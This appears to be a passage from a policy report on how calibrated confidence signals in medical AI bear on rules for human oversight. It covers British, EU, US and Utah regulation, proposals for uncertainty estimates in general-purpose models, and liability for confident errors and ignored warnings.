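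With these methods, a large network could realistically support a claim of 1 in 1,000 if its reviewers or later outcomes are accurate enough to serve as the true answers. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, the single hospital would need 300 years without an error and the network would need three years, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

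## Would reliable signals change the rules on human oversight?

Suppose a hospital network has enough evidence to show that its software's most confident outputs are wrong less than once in 1,000. Whether it may stop reviewing them depends on which rule applies. Some rules require human review at any level of confidence. Under medical-device law, regulators assess how a whole product performs, and the law already allows a product to act alone on some cases and refer the rest to a person. A few newer schemes reduce review as a system builds a track record. Hardly any rule mentions the reliability of a single output, but several would let a developer make use of it.

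### Rules that require a person at any confidence

British law on medical radiation is the clearest example. According to the Care Quality Commission's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, guidance that developers in England must follow, only a qualified and trained person can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an exposure to ionising radiation. AI may support that person's decision but not replace it. The rule covers X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and it applies even if the AI is 99.99% confident.

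This rule covers any image made with ionising radiation, however easy the image is to read and however little harm a mistake would do. MRI, ultrasound and ordinary photographs don't use ionising radiation, so they are exempt. DERM can therefore discharge NHS patients with suspicious moles without a dermatologist, but no software may report a normal wrist X-ray alone, even though a missed melanoma is usually far worse than a missed hairline fracture. The rule makes more sense as radiation protection. Every X-ray carries a small risk, so someone should make sure the patient benefits from it, though a reliable machine could also provide that benefit.

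Under the radiation rule, a hospital can't leave a film unread, but it can still use a reliability signal to put doubtful films at the top of the list, give them more time or send them to a second reader. The Swedish mammography trial cut readings by 44% while a radiologist looked at every examination, so the rule would probably allow a similar scheme in England.

Human review can still become little more than a formality. In the NHS chest X-ray study, the software classified 12,422 films as normal. A radiologist who spent a minute on each would need about 207 hours, and one who spent five seconds would need about 17. The Care Quality Commission's guidance sets no minimum time, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether five seconds amounted to an evaluation. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI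 programme, ai@cam, warns that a "human in the loop" can become superficial, with a person only nominally responsible. More reliable signals would make cursory review more tempting, because almost every film classified as normal would be normal.

European data-protection law deals with nominal review more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Its exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, and none depends on how reliable the machine is. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction for most kinds of data, though not for health data. It treats a decision as automated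 unless a person was meaningfully involved.

The more reliable a signal is, the more closely people should follow it, but following it closely weakens their claim under these tests to have made the decision themselves.

### Approval of the whole product

Device regulators judge whether a product is safe and effective for its intended use, which can include withholding a result in some cases. IDx-DR gives no result for poor photographs, and ChestLink reports only the films that it confidently classes as normal. The law therefore already allows a manufacturer to build a reliability signal into its product, choose a threshold and submit evidence on how the product performs with them. But approval to sell a product doesn't override other rules on how hospitals use it. In England, software with a European certificate for clearing X-rays on its own would still need a person responsible for every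 film.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe how much a device automates compared with current practice and how its outputs fit into clinical work. If users can change settings such as alert thresholds, the manufacturer should explain who may change them, what training those people need, and whether a change applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network. If a device offers a choice of preset operating points, which are thresholds with known performance, the manufacturer should explain how it selected them and how the device performs at each one. The FDA also says that information about the uncertainty of outputs is important, and asks how manufacturers determined their thresholds and calibration.

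Preset operating points would suit the threshold rule, since hospitals differ in how much a review costs them and how often their reviewers err. A manufacturer could seek approval for cut-offs at 98%, 99% and 99.5%, and each hospital could choose among them without leaving the tested range. The draft also covers any calibration that users must carry out regularly, including how to recognise that it has gone wrong. The London screening services needed a procedure like that when their mammography software's cut-off no longer fitted.

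The FDA published the draft on 7 January 2025 and marked it as not for implementation. It doesn't seem to have issued a final version, and even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance indicates a recommendation. A manufacturer could leave out a confidence score and still get approval based on overall accuracy. Two products that are each right 97% of the time would score the same on accuracy, even if one could flag most of its own errors. That difference affects approval only if the manufacturer asks to use the confidence score for something.

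In the FDA's most common route to market, a manufacturer shows that its device is equivalent to an existing one with the same intended use and raises no different questions about safety. If a company that already sells software to assist radiologists wanted the software to handle scans alone where its confidence is high, the change would almost certainly raise different questions, so the company would need a fuller review.

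Whether a clinician reviews a product's output can determine whether medical device law applies to it. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes recent British guidance under which software that listens to consultations is not a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. If a developer with a very reliable uncertainty signal let the letters with the highest confidence go out unread, its product might become a device and need approval for the first time. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a reviewer whether or not the reviewer improves the output.

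### Rules that loosen with experience

Utah has approved pilots that reduce doctors' review in stages. In one, which Becker's Hospital Review described in October 2026, an AI made by Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne without the patient visiting a doctor. It can choose only from a few topical treatments. The table shows each stage and the upper bound that the rule of three would give for the error rate if doctors had found no errors by the end of that stage.

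| Patients | What the doctor does | Upper bound if no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription in advance | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The first stage, which covers the first 100 reviews, provides little evidence. A system that prescribes wrongly for one patient in 100 would get through it without an error 37% of the time. That may be acceptable for acne, because a poor choice of cream usually means sore skin and a change of treatment. The short list of products probably protects patients more than these reviews do.

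An earlier Utah pilot allows an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, and some mistakes there could do much more harm. Politico reported in January 2026 that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% for each class. Checking by class is sensible because a good record with allergy tablets is weak evidence about blood-pressure drugs.

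In both pilots, the amount of review depends on the number of cases handled, not on the software's confidence in each one. After Nolla's 500th patient, a random weekly sample would be as likely to include a high-confidence prescription as one that the software had nearly declined to write. A reliability signal would improve the choice of cases at almost no cost. In the first section's invented example, the least reliable fifth of cases contained 80% of the errors. If Nolla's software could sort its cases that well, a doctor who kept approving the least reliable fifth in advance would see 80% of the wrong prescriptions before patients used them. A random check of the same size would find 20%, and only afterwards. The doctor would still have to check some high-confidence prescriptions at random, for the reasons given in the previous section. Utah runs these pilots under special agreements,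 so it could probably require this without passing a law.

Unlike a signal, count-based stages also have the advantage that nobody has to trust the software's estimate of its own uncertainty. A developer whose software greatly overstates its confidence would still have to get through 500 reviewed patients. The two methods work best together, with full review at first to test the signal and the signal then used to guide later review.

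Other schemes assign a level of autonomy to a whole product. The US-based Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) sorts prescribing AI into four levels, from tools that assist a clinician to fully autonomous systems that follow a set protocol. It places most products now on sale in the lower two levels and argues that the full value of AI requires the upper two. With a reliable signal, one product could work at different levels for different patients. It might renew a routine prescription on its own but only advise the doctor about a patient with failing kidneys. A regulator would then have to approve the rule for moving between levels, which a single label for the product doesn't cover.

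### Britain's plan for staged authorisation

Britain may soon apply staged permission to medical AI in general. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medical device regulator, set up an independent commission in September 2025, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September, sets out the commission's 44 recommendations.

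The commission's main proposal for new models is to authorise them in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a press release, compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, then receive fuller authorisation once it had been shown to be safe in practice. HTN adds that manufacturers might run the early stage with hospitals that have shown they are ready, under extra risk controls, while collecting evidence for full authorisation. The commission also wants regulators to monitor devices throughout their working lives. Its sixth recommendation, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, is to adopt American-style change control plans for adaptive devices.

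While preparing the report, the commissioners discussed several ways of deciding how much trust to extend. In February they considered "earned autonomy", which meant lighter checks before sale for manufacturers with a strong record of responsible practice, according to MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026). The chair stressed that nobody was actively developing the idea. In March they discussed a tiered accreditation scheme for hospitals' "AI readiness" (MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission*, 2026). A later paper, described by Patient Safety Learning (2026), proposed tiers of regulation based on how autonomously an AI agent acts. The commissioners welcomed the tiers but wanted more work on what else should determine the level of regulation.

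The reliability of individual outputs could well be one of those other factors. Even when a careful manufacturer sells a cautious product to a well-run hospital, the product will be wrong about some patients. The manufacturer's record, the hospital's accreditation and the agent's tier don't help a doctor work out which ones.

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who chaired the commission's technology group, came close to this point in the press release when he called for honesty about the uncertainties in these systems, so that patients and clinicians can judge when to question an output. To do that, they need information about each output, but the transparency measures under discussion mostly describe the product. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) expects manufacturers to provide more information through model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) and "dynamic labelling".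 A dynamic label could report the signal's recent record, for example that 98.2% of the outputs given 99% confidence last month were right.

A regulator could use that record to expand automation in stages. At first, people would review every case while the software recorded its confidence. The regulator might then let the software handle the 10% of cases with the highest confidence, and later 30% and 60%, as evidence accumulated for each band. Few patients would depend on the software alone at the start, and the regulator could go back one step if errors rose. If permission covers the whole product, the regulator can only choose between having people review every case and having them review a sample.

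Public opinion may limit how far Britain changes its rules on human oversight. The Health Foundation, a charity that supported the commission's research, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants made accuracy their top priority and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. These priorities conflict when people make a machine's confident outputs less accurate, as the fact-checkers did. Participants might accept audits and a power to suspend the software as oversight, but researchers would need to ask them. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, said that patients want AI to support clinicians, not replace them.

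The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The response makes no immediate legal changes, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The response lists ten priorities for the next year, including earlier access for patients and stronger checks after sale. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), a health bill would, if passed, allow ministers to create a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on outside bodies. Later regulations would have to supply the details.

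Staged authorisation of a product wouldn't by itself change the radiation rule, which governs how hospitals use the product. An AI that reads X-rays could pass every stage, and a hospital would still need a radiologist for each image.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The most detailed requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. Articles 13, 14 and 15 are the most relevant to reliability signals, but none of them requires a confidence score.

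Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to make a system clear enough for users to interpret its outputs and use them properly. The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could change it. A reliability signal would help users interpret outputs, but a provider could choose to state only an overall accuracy figure.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs, overrule them and stop the system. Oversight must also be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness may not achieve much, since the clinicians in the abstention experiment still missed more treatments after having to confirm that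 they should judge for themselves.

Article 14 expressly requires a person to check each output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of names. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Since the legislators required case-by-case checks there and not elsewhere, the natural reading is that other high-risk systems may act on some outputs without prior review, provided that someone monitors them and can step in. Using a signal to decide which outputs a person reviews would fit that reading.

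A court could take a stricter view. A doctor who never learns that the software has sent a patient home can't use the power to overrule it. To be safe, a provider could allow a period in which a person can still reverse each automated decision, as with the next-day X-ray reports in Singapore, though some decisions can't wait.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the accuracy measures in the instructions. The wording is broad enough to include the error rate among cases above a confidence threshold and the share of cases that reach it. A hospital would learn much more from those two figures than from overall accuracy, but the provider can choose which measures to declare unless a technical standard specifies them.

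The Act doesn't set a limit for these figures either. As Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and requires providers to keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level. But neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines give a method for calculating risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers who choose their own method could engage in "risk hacking", picking measurements that put their system in a lower risk category than it belongs in.

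Providers could choose measures that make a reliability signal look better than it is. A provider could report the average calibration error, which hid the weakness on rare conditions in the intensive-care study, or divide its errors by all cases instead of only the automated ones. Gasiola and colleagues favour considering severity first when classifying systems. For a signal, that would mean deciding which errors are serious before asking how often they occur.

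None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply to the listed purposes in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the requirements. The requirements will now apply to the listed purposes from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly.

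It is also not fully clear which products the requirements will cover. Arnold & Porter report that the European Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying systems as high-risk, and that the trade association MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules. Selective systems usually do this, because a learned model produces the score and a fixed rule compares it with a threshold.

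The delay gives the standards bodies time to specify what a provider must report about a signal. If they don't, providers will probably declare whatever they already measure.

### Should general-purpose models have to estimate their uncertainty?

Many specialised products now run on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The AI Act's separate rules for these models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them for wider risks, but none have to provide uncertainty estimates. In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) argue that every general-purpose model should have these estimates.

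Uncertainty estimates could help providers meet several of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to manage foreseeable risks. Wrong outputs are always foreseeable, so a provider could use a confidence threshold to pick out doubtful outputs and study them. Article 10 covers data quality, and some methods distinguish uncertainty caused by ambiguous or mistaken labels from uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data. The provider could use this distinction to decide whether to correct its data or collect more. It could also include calibration plots in the documentation required by Article 11 and record a confidence with each output in the logs required by Article 12. Human overseers could then review the low-confidence outputs first.

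Logging may be the most valuable of these uses. If a hospital stores the confidence with each output, it can later compare those figures with patients' outcomes and check whether the signal is reliable. Without the log, it can't reconstruct the signal's record, especially if the model has changed since.

Their claim about misuse is much weaker. They suggest that if someone tricks a model into writing fake news, low confidence would show that the text might be false. But a model can have high confidence that its text is what the user asked for, and its probabilities may be just as high for fluent text that is false as for fluent text that is true.

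The objection Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova take most seriously is the extra computing required. An ensemble typically has five models, so it needs about five times as much computing to train and run. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computing to train. It switches off random parts of one model and compares the model's answers over 10 to 50 runs. Some single-model methods add only about 10% more computing, but they work only for narrower tasks such as classification. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk and faces stricter duties. A developer whose model took 3 × 10^24 operations would reach 1.5 × 10^25 by training an ensemble of five, and so would take on these duties because it had tried to make the model safer.

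This dilemma does arise, but only in a few cases. The threshold covers computing used for training, whereas repeated runs and consistency checks take place when the model answers. Probes need little extra training, and the largest models exceed the threshold anyway. Repeated runs can also cost far less than a human review. If one answer costs a cent to generate, 50 cost half a dollar, while Skin Analytics charges £17 for a dermatologist to look at one lesion. The same expense would be wasteful for a chatbot that suggests recipes, so cost is a reason to require the estimates for high-stakes uses instead of for every general-purpose model.

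The lack of a standard is harder to overcome. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova describe the ideal as 100% confidence for every right output and 0% for every wrong one. No real system sorts outputs this well. Calibration is a more realistic requirement, but a constant signal like the one in the first section would meet it. Regulators would have to require both calibration and some minimum ability to sort right outputs from wrong ones.

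They would also have to decide whether the estimate refers to each claim or to the whole answer. If a long answer contains 30 claims, each 99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is only 74%. Calibration also depends on the questions. A model's maker can test calibration on public exams, but doesn't know which patients a hospital will ask about.

A compulsory estimate could also give false assurance. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova accept that wrong outputs can still have high confidence and that no method guarantees good estimates when the cases change. GPT-5.6 Sol's inflated estimates would have satisfied a law that merely required a number, and users might have trusted them more because the law required them.

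A smaller duty might achieve most of the benefit. The law could require the maker of a general-purpose model to give business customers the data needed for a signal, such as token probabilities or the output of an internal probe, and to notify them when the model changes. The company or hospital that uses the model in a high-stakes setting has the relevant cases, so it would calibrate the signal on them and be responsible for the result. Developers would reasonably object that competitors can use token probabilities to copy a model, though a single reliability score for each answer would reveal much less.

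### What a confidence-conditional rule would have to specify

A regulator might be tempted to write that software may report a chest X-ray as normal without review when it is at least 99.8% confident. The developer would then control what "99.8%" meant. A sounder rule would limit how many of the films that the software clears may hide a significant problem, say one in 500, and leave the developer to find a signal and a threshold that achieve it. The rule would also have to settle these points:

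- It must define the event that it counts. Gasiola and colleagues note that even a 40% chance of rain can mean different things. One missed finding in 500 films is about one in 167 for a patient who has three films a year. Serious misses need a separate limit from trivial ones, and false alarms need another.
- It must fix the denominator. The software in the NHS chest X-ray study would meet a limit of one in 500 if the rule divided its misses by all films, and fail if the rule divided them by the cleared films.
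- A public authority has to choose the limit and decide whether it is absolute or relative to human reviewers. If radiologists would miss one in 400 of the same films, a limit of one in 500 forces hospitals to keep a less reliable method. A relative limit avoids this, but someone must then measure the radiologists.
- The limit has to hold for named groups of patients as well as on average. Where a group has too few cases for a test, the rule needs a default, and NICE's choice for DERM was to keep human review.
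- Permission should cover one version of the software, at one threshold, in the places where someone has tested it. The rule must state who may move the threshold and which updates suspend the permission until new tests are complete.
- The hospital must keep auditing a random share of the confident cases, and the rule should set in advance how many errors stop the automation. If the hospital decides after seeing the errors, it will be tempted to explain them away.
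- Someone has to take over when the automation stops. A hospital that lets software handle 20,000 films a year would suddenly have about 385 more to read each week.
- The rule must cover the cases that the software passes on, including what the reviewer learns about why they arrived, since a bare notice of abstention can mislead.

Device regulators could use their existing powers to make most of this a condition of approval. For X-rays in England, ministers would also have to amend the radiation regulations. A narrow amendment could keep a named radiologist responsible for the X-rays that software clears, but let that radiologist meet the duty by approving the threshold, reading the audit sample and switching the software off when it fails.

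## Who would be liable for a confident error or an ignored warning?

If ministers made that amendment, a named radiologist would answer to the regulator for every scan that the software cleared. A patient whose bleed the software missed would also want compensation, and the radiation rules don't settle who pays. Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so lawyers have to predict most outcomes from older law. *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), from the Royal College of Radiologists, gives the scarcity of cases as a reason for clinicians' nervousness. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group told Britain's commission on AI in healthcare that the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. A recorded confidence score would change the evidence in such cases, but not the law that applies to them.

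### Negligence and defective products

A patient can usually sue for negligence or for a defective product. Negligence requires proof that somebody owed the patient a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person in that position would have done, and so caused the harm. Product liability requires proof of a defect, but the patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

In England, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did and that opinion has a logical basis. Lawyers call this the Bolam test, after a 1957 case. In the United States, a lay jury usually hears experts hired by each side and then decides what was reasonable. German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice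 Liability*.

Courts also weigh the size of a risk and the seriousness of the harm against the burden of avoiding it. Some American judges have put this as a formula close to the threshold rule, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the first section's example, an output with 84% confidence carries an expected loss of 320. A review costs 10 and cuts the loss to 20, so skipping it looks careless. An output with 99% confidence carries an expected loss of 20 with or without review, so skipping the review looks reasonable. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, stresses that English courts treat this weighing as a framework for judgement, not a formula. Even so, a calibrated signal would give them the probability of error for each output, which they now have to guess.

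On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by a senior judge, published the final version of its statement on AI harms (Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026)). The statement doesn't bind the courts, though lawyers expect it to influence them. It concludes that existing English law can deal with most AI harms. An AI system isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and a hospital can't be liable for its mistakes in the way that an employer is liable for an employee's. But Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) highlights an addition in the final version. Hospitals owe patients a duty that they can't delegate, so a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if it chose and used the AI carefully.

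In the European Union, new product rules are about to take effect. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or first used after 8 December 2026, and its definition of a product includes software. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume part of this in some situations:

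- They presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- They presume the causal link if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect.
- They presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the link is likely.

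The defendant can rebut each presumption. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, so a loan applicant couldn't use it if software wrongly rejected them.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is hard to apply to software. A scanner with built-in AI may count as a product while a chatbot may not, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), and the Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product. American product law varies by state, and courts disagree about whether software alone is a product. A 2008 Supreme Court decision blocks most state claims over devices that passed the FDA's most demanding form of approval. Most AI devices reached the market through a less demanding review, so their makers usually lack that protection.

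### A confident error that the doctor followed

Suppose software reports "no bleed" on a head scan with 99% confidence, the doctor agrees, and the patient has a bleed. The patient would probably sue the doctor and the hospital for negligence. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible when AI only assists. But the doctor might still win. Clyde & Co point out that if relying on the software was reasonable, the defence will argue that the doctor breached no duty and that the claim therefore fails.

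The recorded score would help show that relying on the software was reasonable if the hospital had approved it and it was built for that kind of patient. It would help much less if the patient had symptoms that pointed to a bleed. Under English law the hospital might have to pay anyway because of its non-delegable duty. It could then try to recover the money from the maker under their contract or under a 1978 Act that lets one liable party claim a contribution from another.

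American jurors also seem more lenient toward a doctor whose software made the same mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found, and whether jurors learned its error rates. In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When jurors also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share fell to a third.

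Those were general error rates, and jurors may react differently to a score for the scan in dispute.

If the patient sues the maker instead, a single error proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated signal is wrong on one in every hundred outputs labelled 99%. The patient needs the signal's record. Suppose it shows that outputs with this label were right only 96% of the time. Among 6,000 such outputs, there would be 240 errors, compared with 60 if the label were accurate. The overstatement accounts for the other 180, so there is a 75% chance that it accounts for this patient's error. Civil courts generally require more than 50%. If the outputs were right 98.2% of the time, there would be 108 errors, and the overstatement would account for only 44% of them. With no other evidence, the patient could then lose, even though the software made nearly twice as many errors as a 99% label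 implies.

EU law gives the patient more help. Once a court accepts that the signal was defective, it can presume that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. The patient may not have to show that this particular output was faulty. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* recounts. A lawyer could argue that outputs labelled 99% are such a group, though the argument is untested.

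The signal may also have been accurate when the maker sold it but drifted after the hospital replaced its scanners. Makers can normally avoid liability for defects that arise later, but under the new directive they can't if the cause is software, or a lack of safety updates, within their control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer, so a hospital that moved the threshold well outside the tested range might become liable for the result.

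### A confident result that the doctor overruled

If the software was right about the bleed and the doctor dismissed its finding, the patient would sue the doctor and the hospital for negligence and would have no reason to sue the maker. The recorded score would be powerful evidence against the doctor, because the right answer was on the screen with "99%" beside it.

In the brain-bleed experiment, nearly three quarters of the jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, compared with 56% when there was no AI. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people assume AI gets everything right. A high confidence score would strengthen that assumption, while a recorded score of 62% might make the radiologist's decision look sensible.

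Whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result also affected the verdict. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a follow-up in which a radiologist dismissed a bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. About 75% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only after the AI did. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Jurors apparently reward effort, so a hospital may keep paying for second reads that protect it in court, whether or not they help patients.

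Another series of experiments concerned treatment decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times higher, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a new group of American adults, a group of German adults and 248 German physicians, who resemble the experts German courts appoint.

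| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups judged a doctor most harshly for rejecting advice to give the standard dose. Rejecting advice to give the unusual dose did not clearly protect the doctor, even though the doctor then gave the standard dose. The pattern held, but among Americans the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. They may have become less impressed by AI, or the two survey panels may have differed. None of the four versions included the AI's confidence.

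Most of the doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said they would disregard an AI that disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to liability. If the mock jurors are a fair guide, disregarding the AI often carries a greater risk of liability than following it.

Doctors who overrule an AI are not always negligent in law. Berz argues that they have no duty to obey a machine just because it performs better on average. Such a duty could arise only if the tool has approval and institutional endorsement, applies to the patient, and gives outputs that the doctor can interpret. If a validated tool gives a high-confidence recommendation that fits accepted practice, a reasonable doctor should at least consider it and have a clinical reason for departing from it. Under a harsher rule at one hospital in Shenzhen,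 clinicians are liable for any harm that results from overriding a correct AI recommendation, according to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*.

A rule like that judges doctors by hindsight. If a doctor overrules 50 confident results in a year and is right in 30 of those cases, only the other 20 can lead to a lawsuit. A log of scores, overrides and outcomes would let the defence tell the court about the 30 correct decisions.

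### A low-confidence warning that the doctor ignored

Now suppose that the software reports "no bleed" with 62% confidence and flags the scan for review, but the doctor sends the patient home without looking again. This is the easiest claim to bring, because the warning made the error foreseeable and a second look would have taken little effort. Clyde & Co say that a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs properly risks being found negligent.

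The doctor's best defence is that the warnings were useless. If the software flags 40% of scans and 99% of those turn out to be fine, a responsible body of radiologists may well skim flagged scans too. A log could show how many flags the doctor had to clear that night and how long each scan stayed open. That evidence might shift the blame to the hospital for giving one doctor more flags than anyone could review.

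The maker has a strong defence if the warning was clear and justified, since a system that correctly reports its uncertainty is hard to call defective. But if the system was defective, the doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient under the EU directive, because only the patient's own fault can do that.

That exception matters when patients use the software themselves. In *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, Pinsent Masons quote the taskforce's view that an English court could reduce the damages of a user who ignored an AI system's warnings. It could not reduce them to nothing on that ground. Some American states bar claims by anyone who bears half the fault or more. If a patient there loses $100,000 after ignoring a low-confidence warning from an app, the patient recovers $51,000 with 49% of the fault and nothing with 50%. One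 warning could easily change a juror's assessment of fault by that percentage point. A few states bar recovery by a patient who bears any fault at all.

People may also blame users for what they see as the machine's fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in stories about generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. At first, 36% of them gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI couldn't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user, instead of all going to the company that deployed it, in between 27% and 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for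 the victim's whole recoverable loss, so that the victim can collect from whichever of them has money.

### A confident error that no human saw

When software clears a scan alone, no doctor has misread it, so a patient claiming negligence would have to challenge earlier decisions, such as the hospital's choice of software, threshold and audits. It would be damning if an audit had found too many errors and the hospital had not acted. The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

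A calibrated signal nearly rules out the excuse that an error was unforeseeable, because "99%" is a written forecast that one in a hundred such outputs will be wrong. But a foreseeable error isn't always negligent. Berz points to English case law under which people needn't give up a beneficial activity to remove a very small risk. If a hospital had tested the signal properly, set a sensible threshold and kept up its audits, a court could find that nobody had been careless. A one-in-1,000 error might not be a product defect either. An English patient could still rely on the hospital's non-delegable duty. An American patient might get nothing, because hospitals there are generally liable only for their own or their staff's carelessness.

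Some makers have offered to accept liability themselves. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system IDx-DR, has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance for them. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it. The Royal College of Radiologists says the models proposed for autonomous use include sole liability for the manufacturer and liability shared with hospitals or the government. It wants a national discussion before anyone chooses one.

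Such a promise would also remove the incentive a maker has to set the threshold too low when it expects to pay for only part of the damage.

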